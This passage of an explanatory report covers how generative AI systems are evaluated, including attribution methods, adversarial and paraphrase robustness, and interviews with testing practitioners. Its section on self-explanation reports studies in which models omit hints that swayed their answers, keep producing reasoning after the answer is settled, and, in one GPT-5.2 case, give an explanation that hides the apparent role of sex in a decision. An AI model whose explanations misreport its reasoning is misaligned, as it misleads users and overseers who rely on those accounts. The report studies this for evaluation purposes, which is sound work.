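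The researchers first added irrelevant sentences to prompts, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves, and kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same. FeatureSHAP gave these sentences an average of 1% to 5% of the credit, compared with 16% to 19% for random scores. This is an easy test for a method that deletes parts of the prompt, because the researchers had already checked that deleting the sentence from the full prompt changed nothing. In a harder version, the irrelevant text came from another programming task. GPT-5 mini, which guessed what mattered from the prompt and output alone, gave this text an average of 1% to 3% of the credit, about the same as FeatureSHAP. A model can therefore do well on the test by identifying out-of-place text, without changing the prompt to see what influenced the output.

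The researchers then surveyed 37 people from their academic network. Although the researchers call them practitioners, only seven (18.9%) worked in industry, while 48.6% were PhD students and 21.6% were master's students. Each participant saw six examples with highlighted inputs and rated them from 1 to 5. The median rating was 4 for both faithfulness and usefulness, though the faithfulness rating for one code-generation example was only 3.

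Several participants said the highlights helped them check whether the model had covered their requirements. One planned to rewrite a prompt after seeing that the model gave little weight to part of it. Another worried that they might accept code that handled the highlighted requirements well and overlook problems with the rest.

That worry is reasonable because a low score is ambiguous. The model may have ignored a requirement, or it may have met it without needing to be told. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts names and adds that it must not crash on an empty list. If the model always handles empty lists, or never does, removing the requirement changes nothing, so the requirement gets a low score. The programmer has to read or test the code to tell which case it is.

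To rate faithfulness, participants judged whether the most highlighted parts were also the most important. They could judge this only from their own idea of what should matter, so accurate highlights would get a low rating if the model relied on something strange. The survey also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether people with highlights find more errors than people without them.

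### What the prompt can't explain

An attribution to the prompt divides up the difference between the answer to the full prompt and the answer to an empty one. It doesn't explain what the model itself contributes to the answer. In one of MExGen's examples, the model summarizes a news article about a human skull found beside the M54 slip road near Telford. The summary places the discovery "on a motorway in Shropshire", but neither "motorway" nor "Shropshire" appears in the article as Wei and colleagues print it.

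MExGen usefully traces "motorway" to "M54". "Shropshire" probably comes from "Telford", a town in that county. But the article doesn't say that the M54 is a motorway or that Telford is in Shropshire, so the model must have learned these facts in training. Attributing the output to words in the article can't show where the model learned the facts or whether they are true. Both are true here, but the highlights would look much the same if the model had put Telford in the wrong county.

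Attribution has the same problem with the letters about Kelly and Joseph. It might usefully show that the name "Kelly" made the letter warmer, but it wouldn't show why the model associates the name with warmth.

Even with tabular data, SHAP can show that a gap in employment lowered an applicant's score, but not why the model learned to penalise gaps. A bank can look for the reason in its own training data, and the applicant's row usually contains all the facts the model uses about them. A company that rents a language model can't inspect the training data, even though more of the model's answer comes from that data.

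### Can a model explain itself?

Users can also ask a language model to explain its answer, which they can't do with a credit-scoring model. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an explanation often exists already. But these explanations may not be faithful, meaning they may not reflect what actually influenced the answer.

Researchers often test whether a model's explanation is faithful by putting a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. In a 2025 experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a similar test of 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models mentioned some kinds of hint much less often than others.

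The newer rates look better, but they depend heavily on how researchers identify a mention. Young reports that three methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search also found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, perhaps partly because the answers are shorter. A customer who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

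Even reasoning text that mentions the right factors may not show which of them mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the importance of each step in solutions to maths problems by restarting small Qwen3 models 50 times before and after the step and counting how often the models reached the same final answer. In one solution, two steps looked almost identical because the model wondered in both whether it had made a mistake. One had no effect, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the solutions often failed to identify the important steps.

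Du and colleagues also found that switching on longer reasoning raised the share of solutions with a good chance of success from the first step onwards, from 24% to 61%. They conclude that these problems were effectively solved before the reasoning began, but a high initial chance of success doesn't show that. Someone who can reliably multiply large numbers on paper also has a high chance of success before writing anything, yet still needs the paper. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It used the internal states of nine open-weight models to estimate when each model's answer was settled, and found that the models often kept generating reasoning after that point.

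Another test is to ask a model to change its own decision. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify texts such as film reviews, then edit each text just enough to reverse their own classification. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. When the researchers told the models to identify the key evidence first, the edits matched human explanations better but reversed the classification less often. So a more convincing explanation can be less accurate. However, a model can succeed without much information about its own workings, since changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" would reverse almost any model's classification of a review.

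Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, deal with this problem by comparing a model's explanations with those of other models. They reason that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other language models then predicted the answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

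gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. The models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so their explanations contained real information. But when the explanation came from a model in another family that had given the same answer, the average gain was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points lower. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a sensible account of the case, which a different model can also provide. The small remainder is evidence that models have some information about their own decisions. This suggests that *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes too far in arguing that models have no access to the processes behind their outputs.

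Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Someone who read only the explanation would have missed the apparent role of sex in the decision.

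Mayne and colleagues drew their main cases from tabular datasets, including the old US census data, and turned each row into a short description. They describe extending this to freely written text as an open problem. The best evidence that models can explain themselves therefore comes mostly from yes-or-no tasks, the kind that SHAP and LIME already handle.

For open-ended text, a team can treat a model's explanation of its output as a guess and test it. If a letter describes Kelly as warm and the model's explanation is her volunteer work, the team can delete the volunteer work from the prompt, generate a batch of new letters and count how many still describe her as warm. Using the explanation to choose which part of the prompt to remove takes much less computation than trying every combination.

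### Where SHAP remains in ordinary use

Lenders still use models that predict from tables, and SHAP needs no scalarizer for these. American law requires lenders to give reasons for certain decisions, such as rejecting an application. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SHAP and LIME are widely used to explain complex credit models, although their output doesn't satisfy the law by itself.

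SHAP can also explain a language model whose output is a score or a decision. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applied Shapley values to language models' predictions from financial text and found that the results were consistent with basic principles of finance. Cost was still a notable limitation.

Geng and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace SHAP in lending. They trained XGBoost, a standard tabular model, on 39,239 loans with 24 features per borrower. They showed GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a borrower's data and the predicted risk, and asked for the four most important features. On average, 10–23% of the chosen features were among SHAP's top four. Picking four features at random would give about 17%. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the range to 20–38%.

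The language models had no access to XGBoost, so they could only guess from general knowledge about lending, as would a newer model, though it might guess better. When the researchers supplied the ranking and asked the models to return it in a set format, they reproduced it perfectly in all but one of 3,000 outputs, a total that includes outputs for a simpler credit model. The exception changed a borrower's missed payments in the "Past 2 Years" to the "Past 2 Months". A lender can therefore use SHAP to find the reasons and a language model to write the letter, as long as someone checks the letter against SHAP's list.

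## Testing robustness without a fixed input range or a correct output

LIME and SHAP change an input to find out which parts of it matter. A robustness test also changes the input, but it looks for the change that does the most damage. For a classifier, researchers write the test as

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y)

Here x is the input, such as an image, y is its correct label, and f is the model. The change to the input is δ, and its size, ‖δ‖, may not exceed ε. The loss, L, measures how wrong the model's answer is, so the formula gives the largest loss that a change within that limit can cause.

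The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs. A typical L∞ limit for images is 8/255, which lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Suppose a model scores loan applicants as 0.6 × income + 0.4 × savings, with both values scaled from 0 to 1, and approves anyone who scores at least 0.50. A creditworthy applicant with 0.55 for both values scores 0.55. If each value may change by up to 0.04, the lowest possible score is 0.51 and the applicant is still approved. If each may change by up to 0.10, the score can fall to 0.45 and the model can wrongly reject the applicant.

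Neural networks are too complicated for this kind of arithmetic, so software usually has to search for a damaging change. If a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly and the search finds a damaging change for 350 of those 950, its accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is at most 60%. A better search might find damaging changes for more images, which would lower the second figure. Ordinary accuracy gives little warning of such failures. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an adversary can often reduce even a classifier with better-than-human accuracy to random guessing.

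### What ART automates

ART runs these searches on a model the user supplies. Besides poisoning, it covers extraction (copying a model by querying it) and inference (learning private facts about the training data), according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*.

Unlike the fairness toolkits, ART was first built for images. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* describes the toolkit as mainly for visual recognition systems. Version 1.0 extended it to conventional models and tabular data, because companies often keep their data in tables.

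The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's documentation now says it supports "all data types", such as images, tables, audio and video, and lists generation as a supported task. But none of the modules it lists is named for language models, and the release notes for versions 1.17.0 to 1.20.0 don't add any. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* mentions a new score for "measuring robustness with Generative AI", but the score's full name shows that it uses generative models to measure robustness rather than measuring the robustness of generative models.

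The latest version of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox in June 2026 was 1.20.1, released in July 2025, according to pepy.tech. A company can still use it to test an image classifier, but to test a chatbot the company would have to supply most of the test itself, starting with a definition of a small change to the input.

### Tables already caused trouble

Small changes were hard to define even for tables. Software usually stores a category as several columns of zeros and ones, so "rents" might be [0,1,0] and "owns" [1,0,0]. Switching between them is always an L2 distance of √2, whereas a change in income can be as small as the tester likes. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) describes this as a fundamental problem with the usual distance. A test that limits changes to less than √2 can never switch a category, and a limit high enough to allow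 the switch also lets the test move an income column scaled from 0 to 1 across its entire range.

Robustness tests on tabular data can mislead when they allow impossible values. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested a model that detects intrusions on a computer network. A method designed for images changed 81.8% of the model's predictions, but it produced impossible rows, in which columns that should hold 0 or 1 held values as high as 247,739. After the researchers discounted rows that were invalid or too far from the originals, the figure fell to 0.12%. A version of the method that produced only valid categories changed 42.9% of predictions, and the same discount didn't reduce that figure.

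Discounting impossible rows can also mislead. The model's worst-case robustness score was 73 out of 100 when the methods ignored the table's rules, and 13 when they followed them. An impossible row isn't evidence that the model is either weak or strong, but Silva and colleagues warn that a user could mistake the higher score for evidence of safety.

One alternative is to limit changes by their cost to an attacker, as *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) does. A fraudster can open a new email account for free, but a good credit history takes years to build. *TabularBench* (2024) kept the L2 distance, partly because nobody had compared the proposed alternatives with human judgment.

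ART's definition of a small change was a poor fit for many tables even before people applied it to chatbots. But a table has known columns, so a team can at least specify which values are possible.

### Why text has no ε

| Part of the test | Image classifier | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Input, x | A fixed number of pixels | Text of almost any length, often with earlier messages and documents |
| Limit, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | No pixel changes by more than 8/255 | No known number guarantees the same meaning |
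| Correct answer, y | One class | Often many good answers, or none on record |
| Loss, L | Error on the correct class | Usually a judge's score |

Counting edits doesn't work as a measure of the difference in meaning between two inputs. Adding three letters to "Take the tablets with food" gives "Take the tablets without food", which means the opposite. "Have a meal when you take your pills" changes most of the original words but means much the same.

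A more sophisticated measure uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings, a and b:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two text embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction. Many programs treat two texts as equivalent if their similarity exceeds a cut-off. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested such a check, which was meant to detect when rewriting an instruction changed its meaning. Rewriting "withhold the study drug" as "administer the study drug" gave a similarity of 0.9608, far above the cut-off of 0.60. The check detected none of 56 changes that broke the meaning.

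A stricter cut-off would hardly have helped, because the scores of the bad rewrites (0.832 to 0.9997) and the faithful ones (0.869 to 0.993) overlap almost completely. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a similar example with a different embedding model. Two nearly identical sentences had a similarity of 0.96, which rose to 0.98 after one of them was negated.

Some embedding models did better in Frias's tests. The best two scored faithful rewordings above reversals roughly 80–90% of the time when both shared the same number of words with the original. In ordinary writing, though, a reversal usually keeps most of the original words, while a faithful rewording replaces them. Frias's test sets were small and came from one project, so the error rates may not apply elsewhere, but a single confident mistake about a study drug is enough to show that the cut-off is not a guarantee.

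Even with a perfect measure of meaning, rewording an input without changing its meaning can still change the correct answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes Modern English from Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

These examples show that text input is the reason there is no fixed input range (ε), so a spam filter has the same problem. Open-ended output is why there is no correct output (y) to test against. A chatbot has both problems, and its users can also type anything they like.

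### Are the problems getting harder?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), researchers at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the move to language models has made robustness research less rigorous. (The version for a 2026 conference is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.) They point out that even the bounded test for images, which they call a "toy" problem, remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

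A robustness test for an image model needs a limit on how much the tester can change the picture, because the correct answer depends on what the picture shows. If a tester replaces a cat with a dog and the model answers "dog", the model is right. A safety test for a chatbot usually checks whether the model ever produces harmful content, which would be a failure whatever the user typed. The tester therefore has no reason to stay close to a particular prompt, and the search covers all possible text.

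It is also unclear what counts as a failure. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and when a model repeats a harmful passage that the user pasted in, the user learns nothing new. Failures are also harder to search for than they are in image classifiers. Software can use an image classifier's loss to work out which way to adjust each pixel, and automated searches found worse cases than people could. With language models, people were still finding failures that automated searches missed, although this evidence dates from 2024.

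When a judge scores the model's answers, the judge's errors enter the test results. If a company protects its chatbot with a filter that works much like the judge, the filter will block most of the answers the judge would flag. The chatbot will then get a nearly perfect score, even though the filter and the judge may both miss the same harmful answers. Blanket refusals and unannounced model updates cause the same problems in robustness tests as in fairness tests.

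The other threats that ART covers have also become harder to define. A membership inference test checks whether a particular record was in the training data, which has a yes-or-no answer for a table of 10,000 customers. But a language model may have learned the plot of a Harry Potter book from reviews and encyclopedia articles without having trained on the book. Researchers also rarely have the training data, so they can't easily assemble comparable texts that definitely weren't in it.

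Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that research looks messier because it has moved from artificial problems to real ones. Another is that preventing harmful content should be easier than classifying images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so it is hard to define what the model must never output or to check that it never does. A third is that several layers of protection may make failures rare enough. They accept that such layers help users, but object that complex, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test.

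The strongest evidence against them is that newer models generally resist attacks better. They concede that this may be true in the average case, but see barely any improvement in the worst case. This concession makes the newer title too strong, because a model that fails less often under ordinary misuse is a real improvement for the people who use it. The argument also shows mainly that progress is hard to measure, which is a reason to doubt claims of progress but doesn't prove that there has been none.

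Some tests of generative models have failures as clear as a wrong label, even though the possible inputs are unlimited. For example, when a language model acts as an agent (a program that can use tools such as email), a tester can check whether it sent a message it had no permission to send.

### A success rate needs a number of attempts

The gap between the average and the worst case grows when people can try again. If each attempt has a probability p of causing a failure and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one failure in n attempts is

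1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A 1% failure rate may be acceptable in a tool that drafts birthday messages, but not in a system that must not reveal a secret to a user who can ask 100 times. Two reports can also seem to disagree while describing the same model, since by the formula a 2% failure rate per attempt gives an 18% chance of at least one failure in ten attempts.

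Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose a team runs 1,000 different prompts once each and gets ten failures. Every prompt might fail 1% of the time, so 100 repetitions of any one of them would probably produce a failure. It's also possible that ten prompts always fail and the rest never do, so repeating a prompt would make no difference. The team can't tell which is true without rerunning the same prompts. Real users may also elicit failures more often than the formula predicts, by learning from unsuccessful attempts, or less often, if the provider suspends their accounts.

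A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent attempts without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). A team that sees no failures in 300 attempts therefore can't confidently claim a failure rate much below 1%, and a model with a 1% failure rate will more likely than not fail at least once in 100 attempts.

A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so its robustness figure means little unless testers also report the number of attempts. Most image classifiers give the same answer whenever they receive the same image, so testers learn nothing by repeating an input.

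### Rewording questions that have an answer

One way to recover y is to use questions with known answers and reword them. The test then becomes

max over x′ in R(x) of L(f(x′), y)

where R(x) is a list of rewordings that shouldn't change the correct answer. The list replaces the distance limit. This is an invariance test, since it checks whether the result stays the same when something irrelevant changes. Rewording can also alter fairness results, but here the score is accuracy on a task.

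*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) used about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and 34 models answered every version. On average, a model's answer changed between versions for 15–30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. On MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, paraphrasing lowered the scores of 28 models, left five about the same and raised one.

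Consistency alone is a poor goal because some of the weakest models gave the same answer to nearly every version but were right only about a quarter of the time, the rate expected from guessing among four options. Among the larger models, the more accurate ones were also more consistent.

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two small models lost 6 to 10 percentage points on paraphrased science questions. But Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the apparent sensitivity comes from the scoring. They gave seven models the same questions with 12 different sets of instructions. On one science benchmark, the accuracy of a small model, Gemma 2, ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual automatic scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged whether each answer was right, the standard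 deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between instructions rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

Their own data still show some sensitivity. When people checked the answers to 300 questions, the verdict on 27% of the questions varied across the 12 sets of instructions. Average accuracy hides this variation when answers that become correct offset answers that become wrong. Scoring problems also seem less likely to explain Lunardi and colleagues' results, because that study reworded only the questions and always asked for the answer in the same format.

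*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared paraphrases with other harmless changes. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a model lost under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and similar | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
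| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases did little harm to any of these models except GPT-5, which the researchers ran with almost no reasoning. The researchers suggest that a paraphrase by a language model may make a question easier by standardising its wording. Typos, which real users often make, hurt every model. Letting Claude write out its reasoning raised its accuracy, but reduced the average loss from typos and two similar changes only from 2.8 points to 2.4. Newer models may lose less.

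The figures probably overstate the effect somewhat. Each is the worst result in its group, and the researchers ran each test only once, so some of the losses may be due to chance.

A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Lunardi and colleagues found much more stable rankings, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark. But their 34 models ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, and small losses rarely reorder models that far apart. With six models, one swap between two models with similar scores counts as a changed ranking. A buyer can therefore rely on a benchmark to distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but not to choose between two models a point apart.

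### Who checks the paraphrases?

If 2% of the paraphrases accidentally change the correct answer, a model that understands every question perfectly will still lose about two points, so the test can't reliably detect an effect smaller than that.

Romanou and colleagues had a language model check samples of every kind of change, and three experts check the riskiest kinds. They report that 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. Lunardi and colleagues had only indirect evidence that their paraphrases were sound and planned to check them by hand later. They also instructed GPT-4o mini to avoid negations, which could cause problems with a question like "Which of these is not a mammal?"

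A small hand check can be useful. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) checked 40 paraphrased answers by hand and found one invalid, because the question required a specific answer, such as the name of a country. A language model flagged nine of the full 400. An error rate of around 2% would be low enough to detect a loss of ten points, but too high to detect Claude's loss of 0.4.

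### Tests that carry over

Many products built on generative models still contain ordinary classifiers. If a company uses one to screen the photos that users upload, the pixel values have a fixed range and each test photo has a correct label, so ART's bounded tests work unchanged. These tests cover only the classifier, and the chatbot behind it may still fail. A filter that decides whether to block text is an intermediate case, because there is a correct answer but the company needs a list of checked rewordings instead of a distance limit to test it.

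Invariance tests carry over to the language model itself with some adaptation. Suppose an employer wants to test a chatbot that answers staff questions about leave. The employer writes 200 questions with known answers, adds five rewordings of each, and has its HR staff check that the answers still apply. It runs all six versions of each question, and also runs each original six times because the model's answers vary even when the wording stays the same.

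If the chatbot is right all six times on 180 of the original questions, but on only 164 when the wording changes, rewording accounts for about 16 of the 36 failures. The chatbot got the other 20 questions wrong at least once with the original wording. An employer that skipped the repeated runs would attribute all 36 failures to the rewording.

When a request has no correct answer, a team can compare scores across many outputs instead. *AlienBench* (2026) measures how original language models' ideas are by asking them to describe a creature on another planet. To test whether the wording matters, it compares the models' average scores and rankings on five alternative prompts written by hand, with ten responses per model for each prompt. The paper acknowledges that with only ten responses, chance may explain some of the differences. Even careful rewording can also change the request. One of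 the five prompts says that the creature "evolved" on the planet, which rules out a creature somebody built.

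## What practitioners say about evaluating generative systems

Experiments show that fairness metrics need a scorer once a model writes free text, and that changing the prompt can reverse a result. However, they can't measure how much these problems matter to a company releasing a product. Its staff may find a flawed benchmark good enough, or run out of time before any technical problem comes up. The best evidence of how much these problems matter comes from interviews with the people who do the testing.

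### What twelve practitioners wanted

Between June and August 2024, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people whose jobs included testing language-model systems for representational harm (*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, 2025). Six worked at big technology companies, three at AI start-ups, two at large companies in other industries and one at a nonprofit. Their products included search engines, chatbots and content moderation tools.

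The researchers asked which public measurement instruments participants had used or considered, and what had gone wrong. They also asked about seven criteria they had drawn up beforehand from published research and their own experience.

| Criterion | What a good instrument does | Role in participants' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Measures what people think it measures | Decisive for everyone |
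| Specificity | Fits the system, its use and its setting | Decisive for everyone |
| Interpretability | Gives results that people can understand | Considered later |
| Actionability | Gives results that people can act on | Considered later |
| Reliability | Gives similar results when used in similar ways | A worry, but usually not part of the decision |
| Scalability | Copes with a growing workload | Mattered mainly for checking live products |
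| Extensibility | Lets users adapt it to other systems | Not explicitly considered |

The 12 participants knew of many public instruments, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, but no more than two of them used any one instrument. Some spread is natural because they worked on different products. More importantly, all 12 had rejected instruments as invalid or too general, and five couldn't use any public instrument because of such problems.

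Some faults were easy to see. One participant looked through a dataset meant to measure gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many of its examples merely contained gender-related words. Another said that every public benchmark the team used had a few rows that made no sense. Other tests were sound enough but didn't match the product. A company with a workplace assistant, for example, needed tests based on things that happen at work, so it wrote its own.

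Half of the participants were uncomfortable using public datasets and benchmarks under any circumstances, because of contamination. A model may do well on a benchmark only because its training data included the questions. The invented hiring firm could prevent this by keeping some applicants' records out of its training data. A company that rents a language model can only write private test questions, so outsiders can't compare its results with anyone else's.

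Even a valid score can be hard to use. One participant said that after running a test "you end up with a number" and still have to decide when that number is a problem. Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers publish the scores their instruments give on well-known datasets, so that a team can tell whether a score of 0.3 is unusual. Some participants also put off measuring harms they didn't know how to fix. That is a sensible use of one team's time, but if every team does it, nobody measures the harms that are hardest to fix.

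No participant reported rejecting an instrument because its results were unstable, although changing a prompt can reverse a comparison between groups. The researchers suspect that participants had usually ruled an instrument out for other reasons before instability could matter. Or participants may never have seen the instability, since a team has to repeat a test to notice it.

### Useful instruments that go unused

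Harvey and colleagues distinguish instruments that are not useful from useful ones that practitioners still don't use. The two problems need different remedies. One participant's company had promised not to disclose its customers' data to outsiders, which made public tools a security problem. A tool that runs on the company's own computers might help, but a better definition of stereotyping wouldn't. Another participant couldn't use certain datasets because of licensing rules, and two sometimes built new instruments because they had no time to look for existing ones.

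Another company wanted fairness tests to work like ordinary software tests, with perhaps 30 cases that the system had to pass before every release. A benchmark of thousands of prompts is hard to reduce to 30 cases, and because outputs are random, an unchanged system can pass one run and fail the next. If a chatbot has a 1% chance of giving a bad answer to each case, it will fail at least one of the 30 in about 26% of test runs. Someone may then waste a day looking for a bug, or learn to rerun the test until it passes.

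These interviews can't show how common any of the problems are. The researchers sent cold emails to 73 practitioners, which led to one interview. Many people declined because of confidentiality agreements, and those who accepted may have had more trouble than most. Participants named no criteria beyond the researchers' seven, but the researchers had asked about those seven directly, which makes this weaker evidence that the list is complete.

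### How product teams test language models

Most teams that build on a language model have no specialist in representational harm. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025 about product evaluation in general, which includes fairness. Most built on existing models accessed through a provider's interface. Their products included a tool that summarises clinical conversations, a voice assistant for cars and a creative-writing assistant.

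| Practice | Participants (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with experts in the field | 15 |
| Turning vague goals into criteria | 14 |
| Choosing practical metrics | 14 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Agreeing with colleagues on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Making informal "vibe checks" | 12 |
| Turning one-off tests into reusable ones | 11 |
| Arguing for time and money to evaluate | 10 |
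| Documenting methods for others | 6 |

In a vibe check, someone tries the product and judges whether the answers seem right. The maker of the writing assistant did this methodically, running similar prompts for different fictional characters and recording marks out of ten in a large spreadsheet. Each mark reflected only the maker's own judgment of whether the reply sounded like a real person speaking.

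Automated tests were common too, but participants trusted them less. Nobody reported running a broad benchmark suite on their product, and one participant called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for testing one. Only three were using a language model as a judge. Feedback from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons is also limited because it doesn't record why a user rejected an answer. A lawyer, for example, may have found an invented case, an outdated law or a missing exception.

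Teams relied on manual checks before ChatGPT existed. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a survey from that period in which 71% of people working on text generation trusted manual inspection more than automated methods. They also cite a later study in which teams at Microsoft spent about 77% of their effort on manual testing. Large companies therefore work this way too, not just small ones without testing staff, and the difficulty seems to come from generated text in general rather than from recent chatbots.

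### Why a bad result may not lead to a fix

Seventeen of the 19 participants had trouble using evaluation results to improve their systems, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. One team tested its training chatbot with a range of people, including a young Black woman who found it patronizing. The team accepted the criticism but didn't know whether to change the chatbot's instructions, its persona, the length of its answers or the order of its questions.

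Numerical scores can be just as unhelpful. Many products search a company's documents and pass what they find to a language model, which writes the answer. If the answer is wrong, the search may have returned the wrong document, the instructions may be unclear, or the model may have misread a good document. A participant whose system scores 4.6 out of ten can't tell from the score which of these to fix. With tabular models, practitioners often had a standard response to a warning that the data had changed, such as retraining on newer data.

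The researchers advise changing one thing at a time and recording what happens. For a product with four components and three possible settings for each, testing every alternative setting on its own takes nine tests, including the baseline, while testing every combination takes 81. The shorter method is worth starting with, but it will miss a fix that works only when two components change together. A participant who reads only five answers before and after a change also can't tell an improvement from random variation.

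They also advise teams to plan their response before running a test by writing down, for each component, the most likely failure, how they will notice it and what they can adjust. One participant similarly linked every test to a product requirement, so that a failed test showed which requirement the product had not met. These suggestions come from teams that seemed to be doing well, and the study didn't test whether other teams improve by adopting them.

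Part of the gap is organizational. One participant kept asking colleagues what they would do about a low score for groundedness, meaning whether the retrieved documents support an answer. The best reply was that they would watch for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad enough score would lead them to withdraw the product. A more precise metric wouldn't have helped, because the company hadn't decided how any score would affect the product. Another participant described problems that colleagues knew about before release and promised to fix later, but never did.

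### Are informal checks good enough?

Earlier research mostly treated manual checks as a stopgap until better metrics arrived. van der Maden and colleagues argue that manual checks are a reasonable response to how language models work, and that researchers should help teams improve these checks instead of replacing them. A general benchmark can't cover one company's specific use. People can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is good, and familiar metrics often don't show what to change. Many teams also think new evaluation platforms aren't worth the time they take to learn.

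The case for informal checks is persuasive for qualities such as humour or tone, which a person can judge from a few examples. Learning a new platform takes a lot of effort, which explains why teams use informal checks but doesn't show that the checks work. The study relied on participants' accounts of their own practice and didn't compare the problems that different methods find. People who had given up on evaluation were also unlikely to volunteer for an interview about it.

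Informal checks are much weaker for comparing groups. Suppose a model puts a stereotype in 10% of its reference letters for women and 5% of those for men. Someone who reads 20 letters of each kind will find at least as many stereotyped letters for men as for women about 39% of the time. Twenty letters per group are too few to show the difference reliably, however carefully they are read.

The result also depends on who reads the output. The team behind the training chatbot had tried it and noticed nothing patronizing. An informal check by people with similar backgrounds can miss the problems that a fairness test looks for.

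One participant sensibly combined the methods, first prompting manually to learn what to look for, then generating many more answers with different models, prompts and temperatures and putting them in a spreadsheet for users to rate. A team could also use this spreadsheet to test fairness by adding the relevant group to each row and computing the differences between groups, for example with Fairlearn.

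### Can toolkit use rise while tools are missing?

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025, seems at first to contradict these interviews. (Deng also led the 2022 sessions in which practitioners tried Fairlearn and AIF360.) Studies before 2022 found that few practitioners knew the fairness and explanation toolkits. Studies since 2023 describe practitioners using Fairlearn, AIF360 and AIX360 at work, and adapting SHAP and LIME explanations to show what their colleagues or customers need.

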